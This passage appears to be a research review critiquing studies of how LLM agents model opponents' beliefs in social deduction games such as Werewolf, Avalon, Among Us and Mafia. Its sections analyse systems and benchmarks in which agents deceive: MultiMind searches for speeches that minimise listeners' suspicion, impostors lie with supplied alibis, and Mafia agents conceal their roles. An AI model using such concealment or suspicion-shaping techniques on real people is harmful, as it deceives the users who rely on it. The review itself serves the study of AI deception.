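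In the all-pay auction, the paper's sampling formula makes a level-1 opponent bid 1 about 67% of the time, 2 about 22% and 3 about 7%. Against this opponent, bidding 2 would earn an average of 7.4 and bidding 3 would earn 8.1, because 3 also beats a bid of 2, but the scoring counts only 2 as correct. By that standard, a player that maximised its expected payoff would go one level too high against every opponent from level 1 to level 8, and so would be within one level of the "right" answer 90% of the time. The models were within one level 78–90% of the time.

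The same problem affects one of the paper's examples of failure. In the modified 11–20 game, the right answer against a level-9 opponent is 50, but the models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back on the level-0 move. Yet 70 was the better choice against the opponent's actual mixture of moves, since choosing 70 earns 70 and choosing 50 earns about 68 on average.

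This calculation means that low accuracy in the auction and the Nash demand game is poor evidence that the models misread their opponents. Their written reasoning identified the opponent's level well in this setting. It was much less accurate when the moves were more random, but those histories also contained less information. In the most random setting, a level-1 opponent in the modified 11–20 game makes its characteristic move only about 3 times in 30. The calculation does not show that the models worked out expected payoffs, since they saw only 30 moves and scored higher in the ring game than a player who did so would.

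Zhang and Sarkar also report that models did better when they wrote explicitly about what the opponent expected them to do. Sonnet was right in 40% of trials with such a statement and 19% of those without. The gaps for the other three models were smaller but in the same direction. However, the statements may have been more common in the easier games. They also say that the better models made such statements more often, but their figures contradict this. Sonnet made them in 6% of trials and was right about 21% of the time overall, while DeepSeek made them in 66% and was right about 18% of the time.

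In hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 chose far better once Xie and colleagues told it what its opponent expected, which is better evidence that the main limit is knowledge of the opponent. The guessing games also support this, since a little randomness in the opponents' play removed most of K-Level Reasoning's advantage. Current models therefore seem better at calculating a long chain of replies than at finding out which chain applies to a given opponent.

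An agent also has to revise its estimate of an opponent's depth of reasoning during a game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft on the older Qwen 2.5 models, Teo (2026) argues that language models stay at one level throughout. In a game where players contribute to a shared pot, people's contributions fall over ten rounds, while the models' stayed flat or rose. Teo attributes this to the models failing to update their beliefs. But the models played with copies of themselves, and players have little reason to change their beliefs when everyone keeps contributing.

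### What did high scores on nested-belief stories show?

Earlier claims about deep reasoning in language models were based largely on stories followed by questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" Hi-ToM, a 2023 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, goes up to fourth-order beliefs. Street and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models matched adults on higher-order questions.

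*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the wording of such questions makes them seem harder than they are. If all four people watched together as the cake was last moved, that one event settles what everybody thinks, and the reader can ignore the nesting. The paper therefore defines a question's effective order as the number of separate events needed to settle its layers.

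By this measure, only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions (2.5%) are truly fourth-order, and the average effective order is 2.07. For 85% of the questions, the correct answer is also the answer to a simpler question or the object's real location. In Street et al.'s test, no statement has an effective order above three. The test's published levels also count the reader's own belief, so its "sixth-order" statements involve only three or four nested attitudes. You et al. used a language model to find the relevant events in this test's stories, so that audit is less certain than the one of Hi-ToM.

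They then wrote new stories in which every layer depends on a different event. When answering directly, four frontier models averaged 73.5% on first-order questions but only 20.0% on fourth-order ones. GPT-6 Sol fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. With extended thinking, the four models averaged 60.5% on fourth-order questions. People did badly too, but the study tested them on only three stories, which they could not reread.

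When the models reasoned step by step without extended thinking, their average scores from first to fifth order were 90%, 62%, 50%, 39% and 35%. From second order on, these scores are close to what an agent would get if it were right 80% of the time at each step, though this may be a coincidence. In two smaller models that You et al. examined closely, many wrong answers at fourth order were correct answers to a lower-order question, which suggests that the models lost track of whose perspective the question was about.

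The proposed remedy, HopTrace, is a form of explicit opponent model. A language model reads the story once and records who saw each event and who knew that they saw it. A conventional program then answers the nested questions from that record. Without extended thinking, HopTrace answered 70.3% of fourth-order questions correctly, compared with 48.3% for the best alternative. It used 4,235 tokens per story, while two methods that called the model repeatedly used about 86,000 and 165,000.

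The same idea could shrink the record in Werewolf. Everyone hears the daytime speeches and knows that the others hear them, so most of the 216 second-order entries about who heard what would repeat the public history. An agent would need separate entries mainly for private events, such as the Seer's checks. But HopTrace handles definite beliefs about facts, such as where an object is. It cannot represent how far player 4 trusts player 1 or what player 4 infers from a hesitant answer, and these are the beliefs a Werewolf most needs to predict.

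### What if the opponent thinks further ahead?

An agent that reasons to a fixed depth can be manipulated by one that reasons more deeply. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, argue that this weakness follows from the logic of nested models and has no direct solution. The agent can consider only opponents that reason less deeply than itself. When it meets a deeper one, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among those shallower opponents.

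Suppose player 4 knows that player 6 is a Werewolf and that one of the other five players is the partner. Player 3 has a 20% chance of being that partner. Player 4 assumes that a Werewolf votes against its partner 10% of the time and that an innocent player votes against player 6 50% of the time. If player 3 votes against player 6, player 4 lowers the chance that player 3 is the partner to about 5%. But a Werewolf that has worked out how player 4 interprets votes will always vote against its partner, in which case the correct probability is 33%. Player 4 applies Bayes' rule correctly, but its estimate is too low because its assumptions don't allow for a Werewolf that anticipates its reasoning.

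An agent that reasons one order deeper could still be exploited by an opponent that reasons deeper still. Alon and colleagues instead give an agent that plans with nested beliefs an anomaly detector and a fallback policy. The detector looks for behaviour that does not fit the opponents the agent can model. When it finds some, the agent switches to the fallback policy, which does not depend on its beliefs about the opponent. The agent can therefore tell that it is being deceived without understanding how, and the threat of the switch deters opponents from exploiting it. This led to fairer outcomes and less exploitation by deeper-reasoning agents in two games, one with partly shared interests and one with directly opposed interests.

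The threat works only if the deceiver can foresee it and has something to lose. The detector could also be hard to transfer to open conversation, where innocent players often behave oddly. If it wrongly flagged each innocent player 5% of the time, a village with five of them would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day. Werewolves could exploit this by provoking innocent players into behaving unusually.

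### Deeper beliefs only for strong suspects

Saad and colleagues use a less demanding approach in *AVCORP*, their collection of generated Avalon discussions. After each round, an Investigator on the good side writes two explanations for each of the four other players, one assuming the player is good and one assuming it is evil. It then rates its suspicion of each player on a five-point scale from minimal to extreme and records what it thinks the player believes. It also records what the player wants the Investigator to believe, but only if it rated that player "Strong" or "Extreme". In one example, the Investigator decides that a strong suspect hopes ambiguity will delay an accusation.

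The restriction saves little, since at most four players could need such an entry. Asking only about attempts to influence the Investigator saves more, because a full set of beliefs about every pair of players would be much larger.

The rule is also weak against a skilful deceiver. If the deceiver avoids suspicion, the Investigator never asks what the deceiver wants others to believe. Player 3's vote against its partner, for example, would lower suspicion of Player 3 and make this scrutiny less likely when it would be most useful. An agent could instead use its extra reasoning on the players whose claims would change its vote, whether or not it suspects them.

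The written analyses named both evil players at the end of 93.2% of the 250 games, compared with 16.7% for random guesses. A single analysis would probably score lower, because Saad and colleagues generated two for each round, and for most rounds a judge that could see the true roles chose between them. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on the analyses. Its best version solved 18 of 25 new games, the same number as Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-5.6 Sol. In 20 games played by people, trained versions named exactly the two evil players in 20–47% of games on average, while the untrained model did so in 20% or 40%, depending on the prompt.

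None of these results shows that second-order beliefs helped, or that restricting them to strong suspects did. The training rewarded the model for following the rule, and no version omitted the rule or left out second-order beliefs entirely. The Investigator's task is to detect deception, so its results are weak evidence of how deeply a Werewolf needs to reason about others' beliefs.

There is very little direct evidence from language-based deception games on whether second-order reasoning helps. ReCon's ablations removed role guesses and first-order reactions, but not second-order beliefs. Xie and colleagues could not score GPT-5.4's more deeply nested reports in hide-and-seek, a game without conversation. The case for stopping at second order comes from simulated programs, number games and studies of people. A direct test would give the same Werewolf agent a record limited to order zero,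 first order or second order, keep the number of tokens equal, and compare its wins against opponents whose depth of reasoning is known.

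## Does an explicit opponent model make an agent better at the game?

An agent with a flawed record may still play better than one with no record. In the Werewolf games of Gao and colleagues, the village won nearly twice as often when every agent saw role probabilities. But showing them to only one side gave such odd results that it is unclear who benefited.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares the same language model with and without an explicit opponent model, using a prompt suited to each condition. Both versions should get the same amount of computation, because an agent without an opponent model could use the spare tokens to reason for longer. Researchers should report results separately for each role, since an opponent model might help a Villager find Werewolves but do little for a Werewolf. They also need a measure besides winning, such as how much a speech changed the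 listeners' suspicions.

Mittal argues that the game's incentives must also distinguish reasoning about other players from simple habits. An agent can do well in ordinary Werewolf by voting for whoever looks most suspicious, but in Mittal's game this habit can let the Jester win.

Researchers need nearly 400 games per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 60%, but most experiments in this field use between 20 and 100.

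### Planning speech to lower suspicion

*MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents the system built most directly for concealment. The system plays One Night Ultimate Werewolf, in which one Werewolf faces a village team of four. The game has one night, three rounds of discussion and one vote, and the village wins if the Werewolf is among the players with the most votes.

MultiMind prepares a speech in four steps:

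1. A language model reduces each player's statements to short triples, such as "player 1, suspects, player 3".
2. A small network with 25 million parameters reads the triples and fills in a table, B. The entry B[j, i] is the probability that player j takes player i for a Werewolf.
3. A search program tries out combinations of up to three triples that the agent could express next. It predicts the resulting table for each and picks the combination that makes the total suspicion of the agent, the sum of B[j, i] over all other players j, as small as possible.
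4. A language model turns the chosen triples into sentences.

Zhang and colleagues call the beliefs in B second-order, but they are first-order by the count used here. The network learned them from 5,000 games in which language-model agents named their suspects after every speech. Its input also includes labels for facial expression and tone of voice. In games between agents, the speakers choose these labels themselves, and removing them lowered the win rate only slightly.

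The search's goal of avoiding suspicion suits a Werewolf better than a Villager. Each listener's suspicions add up to one, so any suspicion the speaker avoids goes to someone else. The Werewolf can usefully shift suspicion onto any of the four other players, but a Villager can do so only onto the Werewolf.

The table shows win rates against ReAct, an agent that reasons from the raw observations without a belief module. All agents used Gemini 2.0 Flash. The MultiMind rows come from 50 games per side and the last row from 30 games in total.

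| Agent playing against ReAct | Wins as Werewolf | Wins as village | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMind, 1,000 search steps | 84% | 50% | 67% |
| MultiMind, 500 search steps | 84% | 48% | 66% |
| MultiMind, 200 search steps | 76% | 26% | 51% |
| Gemini predicts the beliefs, 200 search steps | 78% | 28% | 53% |
| Random search, 500 steps | 76% | 38% | 57% |
| Breadth-first search, 500 steps | 80% | 42% | 61% |
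| Depth-first search, 500 steps | 68% | 20% | 44% |
| ReAct | 77% | 23% | 50% |

MultiMind did no better than ReAct when it searched for only 200 steps, even though its belief network was unchanged. The predicted beliefs helped only when the agent also searched long enough to find a good speech. ReAct got no comparable extra computation, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the gain comes from modelling beliefs and how much from considering hundreds of possible speeches. A useful control would run an equally long search but score speeches without using the listeners' beliefs.

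The village's larger gain (25 points against the Werewolf's 7) may reflect team size, since a village team contains four copies of the agent and the Werewolf plays alone. Zhang and colleagues also ran 400 games with randomly mixed players, and in these the two gains over ReAct were about equal. MultiMind won 70.9% of its games as the Werewolf and 44.4% on the village team, compared with 58.2% and 33.0% for ReAct. However, the Werewolf figures come from only 86 games for MultiMind and 79 for ReAct, and another agent without MultiMind's belief table won 67.1% as the Werewolf.

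MultiMind's Werewolves also received fewer votes, 1.05 per game compared with 1.20 to 1.44 for the other agents. The vote count is better evidence of concealment than the win rate, because the speech was meant to change votes.

Eight volunteers then played ten games each with four agents. MultiMind won 42.2% of its games, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning to choose discussion tactics won 40.6%. These percentages fit 27 and 26 wins in 64 appearances, a difference of one win. Zhang and colleagues did not split the results by role, so the results don't show whether MultiMind was better at deceiving people.

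### Calculating roles outside the language model

GRAIL, the Avalon agent in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, plays only on the good side in a six-player version without Merlin. It tries to identify the two evil players.

The researchers motivate it with a puzzle. Two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob went on a quest that failed, and so did Carol and Dave. Each pair must include an evil player, so Eve, the fifth player, cannot be evil. Versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters missed this, and a sample answer gives every player a 0.5 probability of being evil.

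GRAIL avoids such mistakes by calculating probabilities in a factor graph, a network that links unknown quantities to the rules and evidence that constrain them. One rule requires exactly two evil players. A small neural network, trained on more than 100,000 online games but not their conversations, uses the teams, votes and quest results to estimate how likely each player is to be evil. An algorithm then passes these estimates through the graph until they are consistent with one another.

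The language model contributes only a judgement of whether the discussion should make a player look more evil, less evil or neither. The software turns this into a prior probability of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5. If β is 0.1, "more evil" gives 0.6, which multiplies the odds that the player is evil by 1.5. A player with a 0.4 probability of being evil would rise to 0.5, ignoring the rule about two evil players. Keeping β small limits the damage when a lie misleads the language model.

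The program also decides how to vote. GRAIL always approves the first proposal. After that, it supports a team only if it rates every member as more likely good than evil. Its votes therefore follow its beliefs by design, which removes the gap between belief and action that appeared when language models chose their own actions.

GRAIL won 75% of 80 games against four kinds of evil team, compared with 71% for the full DeepSeek-R1 and 43% for ReCon. GRAIL won three more games than DeepSeek-R1, but it produced about 4,000 tokens per game, while the reasoning agents produced about 45,000.

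The researchers also tested the parts of GRAIL separately. Using only the graph, with no judgements from the conversation, the agent won 75% of its games even when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote its messages. When its beliefs came only from the language model's judgements, the win rate fell sharply as the model got smaller. Most of the benefit for small models therefore comes from a calculation that doesn't use what players say. At every model size, the full system beat a plain agent using a similar-sized model. This comparison is fairer, although GRAIL also benefited from its training games and fixed voting rule.

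In a further experiment, three agents and one person played on the good side against two people on the evil side. Teams with GRAIL won 10 of 15 games, and teams with OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini won 4 of 15 (p = 0.054). GRAIL's votes also distinguished good teams from bad ones better than people's votes did. But it often failed to explain its reasoning persuasively, and its messages were so repetitive that people could easily spot it.

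### Who benefits from better role probabilities?

*CSP4SDG* separates role inference from play altogether. It reads records of finished games and calculates roles from four kinds of information. Confirmed roles and facts such as a failed quest rule out impossible assignments. Direct claims ("I am Percival") and weaker hints, such as a vote for a team, then change the score of each remaining assignment, a:

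S(a) = (product of w over the claims that a makes true) × (1 + sum of the weights of the hints that a makes true)

Here w is large, while a hint's weight is small and can depend on how much the hint reduces uncertainty. Dividing each score by the total gives a probability.

Suppose w is 10 and one of six players claims to be Percival. The claim raises the speaker's probability of being Percival from 1/6 to 10/(10 + 5), or 0.67. The formula gives the same weight to a false claim by Morgana. If the real Percival then makes the same claim, each of the two has a probability of 0.42. The paper proves that its treatment of claims is nearly exact when all claims are true, but players in these games have good reason to lie.

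The table shows the average probability that each method assigned to players' true roles in recorded Avalon games where no good player lied about their role. The averages include the role of the player whose point of view the method uses.

| Point of view | Random guess | Calculation from hard facts | With claims and hints | Language model alone | Language model shown the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
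| Loyal Servant | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Assassin | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Morgana | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

Better role inference of this kind mainly helps the player trying to detect deceivers. The calculation raises the Loyal Servant's score by 27 points and the evil players' scores by only 3. The evil players start with higher scores because they know each other. They still need to learn which good player is Merlin, but a failed quest gives them almost no information about that. In a larger set of games without conversation, adding hints slightly lowered Morgana's score in six-player games, from 0.584 to 0.577.

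The language model's own scores are too low to be a useful comparison. An Assassin who correctly reports only its own role and Morgana's scores 2/6, or 0.33, but the model scored 0.13. Either it ignored roles it had been told or the prompt failed to convey them. The last column is more informative because it shows that a model may not use an accurate record even when the record is in its prompt. An Assassin that copied the calculated probabilities would have scored 0.61, but the model scored 0.44 after reading them.

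Neither system addresses the failures that matter most to a deceiver. Both track players' roles but not what listeners believe, so they cannot predict whether player 4 would accept a false Doctor claim. *CSP4SDG* produces no messages. GRAIL passes its beliefs to a language model that writes the messages, and nothing in the graph stops that model from revealing too much. If GRAIL played Merlin, the prompt would include its certainty about who the evil players are. GRAIL's messages contained fewer hallucinations than the plain agent's, but still contained some.

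### What win rates hide

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measures deception by its effect on listeners. His benchmark, AmongUs-X, covers 8,718 games of *Among Us* and 21 models from seven families. Crewmates do tasks while one or two impostors try to kill them. Before and after each discussion, the software prompts every living agent to estimate how likely each other player is to be an impostor.

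From these answers and the game log, Mirakhor calculates eight measures. They cover detection, deception, influence on votes, changes in belief, agreement within a team, truthful alibis, coordination, and progress towards the goal while surviving. For an impostor i, the measure of deception is:

ΔS = average over crewmates j of (j's suspicion of i before the discussion − j's suspicion of i afterwards)

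ΔS is the average drop in crewmates' suspicion of impostors after a discussion. If three crewmates' suspicions change from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, ΔS is −0.1. When each of the 21 models played against copies of itself, its average ΔS was negative, ranging from −0.005 to −0.167, so crewmates on average suspected impostors more after the discussions. Mirakhor concludes that impostors win by killing efficiently and surviving, without deceiving anyone.

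That conclusion goes too far, because the measure has no baseline. Crewmates share real evidence, so suspicion of an impostor should rise even if the impostor lies well. If suspicion rises by 0.1 when it would have risen by 0.3 had the impostor stayed silent, the impostor has deceived the others but still scores −0.1. A better test would compare the same meeting with and without the impostor's speeches.

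The results on ratings are more convincing. Mirakhor matched 20 models against each other in 6,798 games and rated each one by its win rate in each role. Crewmates' ratings correlated strongly with how accurately they identified impostors (0.81). Impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with ΔS (0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.42). They correlated more strongly with the measure that combines kills and survival (0.47), but some of that correlation is built in because killing crewmates is one way to win. The results for deception were similar under other rating formulas.

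Win rates also depend heavily on the rules. When models played copies of themselves, crewmates won 94% of games with four crewmates and one impostor but 46% with a second impostor. In 26 of 37 pairs of models that played each other in both roles, the crewmates won more often whichever model played them.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) reports a similar result from 1,100 games of *Among Us*. Impostors mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies. They equivocated more under social pressure, but this rarely improved their win rates.

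With four crewmates and two impostors, the average detection score in AmongUs-X (one minus the Brier score) was 0.749, although Mirakhor describes detection as solved. A crewmate who gave each of the five other players a 0.4 probability of being an impostor would score 0.76 at the start of the game.

The evidence that the reported beliefs are calibrated is also doubtful. The calibration table for games between different models implies that only 2–6% of the players being judged were impostors, even though at least one in five of the other living players must be an impostor in these games. In games between copies of the same model, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was much larger, about 11 percentage points.

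The benchmark also helps its impostors. After a kill, the software gives the impostor an alibi and three lies to choose from, and it rejects speeches that admit to the kill. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would give themselves away without this help.

### Hiding without an opponent model

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, tested how well agents conceal themselves without any separate record of the other players. GPT-4o agents played 35 ten-player games of Mafia in which they could speak whenever they chose. A GPT-4-Turbo detector read these games and 28 games between people, with the roles removed, and named two suspects in each. It read each game several times, each time stopping at the end of the next day.

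On average, the detector correctly named at least one Mafia member in 52.3% of its readings of the agents' games and 58.6% of its readings of the human games. It named both Mafia members in 8.1% and 12.6% of readings, respectively. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people.

The difference between the detector's results on agent and human games is too small to show that the agents deceive better than humans. After the second day, the detector had found a Mafia member in 18 of the 35 agent games (51%) and 16 of the 28 human games (57%). After the fourth day it did better on the agents, succeeding in seven of the nine agent games that lasted that long and five of the eight human ones. Random guessing would also succeed slightly less often in the agent games, because those games had more players on average.

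The transcripts also differ greatly in length: by the reported averages, an agent game runs to about 29,500 words and a human game to about 430. Kao and colleagues reply that long transcripts did not overwhelm the detector, because it improved as it saw more days. But if all the agents write long, similar messages, a Mafia member may blend in without any skill at lying. The study does show that an agent without an opponent model can be hard to identify, at least for an older detector.

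### Does the record cause the failures?

These may be general weaknesses of language models that an explicit record only makes visible. Mirakhor's memory experiment supports this for hallucination. The hallucination rate was 59.8% for agents with no memory and 64.5% for agents that wrote free-form notes. Writing notes did not help, but it was not the main source of the errors either.

A structured record brought the rate down to 7.8%. It had fixed fields for rooms visited, players seen and suspicions, and it separated what an agent had witnessed from what others had said. Impostors also had a field for their claimed alibi, which should help them avoid contradicting an earlier lie. The full system also rejected statements that conflicted with the log. Without this check the rate was 26.3%, so the record may account for only part of the reduction.

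Kao and colleagues describe another error unrelated to opponent modelling. A Mafia agent confused the night vote on whom to kill with the daytime vote because the two prompts used similar words. The researchers fixed this by changing the wording.

Some failures do depend on the agent keeping explicit estimates of its opponents. In the ReCon experiments, adding role guesses made concealment worse when the agent had no chance to revise its message. In hide-and-seek, a trained model made less accurate forecasts when it built on its own earlier estimates than when it received the true values, a mistake that an agent without stored estimates cannot make.

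Comparisons can also be unfair to agents that write down their beliefs, because a hallucinated belief is visible only if the agent records it or a researcher asks about it. Leaks and contradictions, by contrast, can be found by anyone who reads the public transcript. A fair test should therefore question agents with and without written records in the same way, as MafiaScope does by putting questions to a copy of the conversation.

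### Do reasoning models make the module unnecessary?

A reasoning model can work out what other players know before each move, so it may have less need for a separate module. DeepSeek-R1 nearly tied with GRAIL at detection, which supports this, at least for the full model. Its distilled versions with 70 and 8 billion parameters did much worse, and GRAIL with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the 70-billion-parameter distilled version. The separate module was still worth having for an agent that must use little compute or answer quickly.

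AmongUs-X includes three newer models with and without extended reasoning, each in 60 games against copies of itself:

| Model | Detection score, without → with reasoning | ΔS as impostor, without → with reasoning | Wins as impostor, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.818 → 0.851 | −0.034 → −0.116 | 25% → 17% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.845 → 0.856 | −0.078 → −0.123 | 20% → 25% |
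| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.809 → 0.822 | −0.037 → −0.056 | 25% → 27% |

Reasoning improved detection in all three models, while suspicion of the impostors rose more. The crewmates could reason too, so this does not show that reasoning made the impostors worse liars. To separate the effect on lying from the effect on detection, researchers would have to let only the impostor reason.

All of these agents also used Mirakhor's structured record, so the table compares agents that reason with agents that don't, rather than comparing reasoning against a module. For a Werewolf, the more relevant comparison would be between MultiMind and a reasoning model given as much computation as MultiMind uses for its search, measured by the number of votes each receives.
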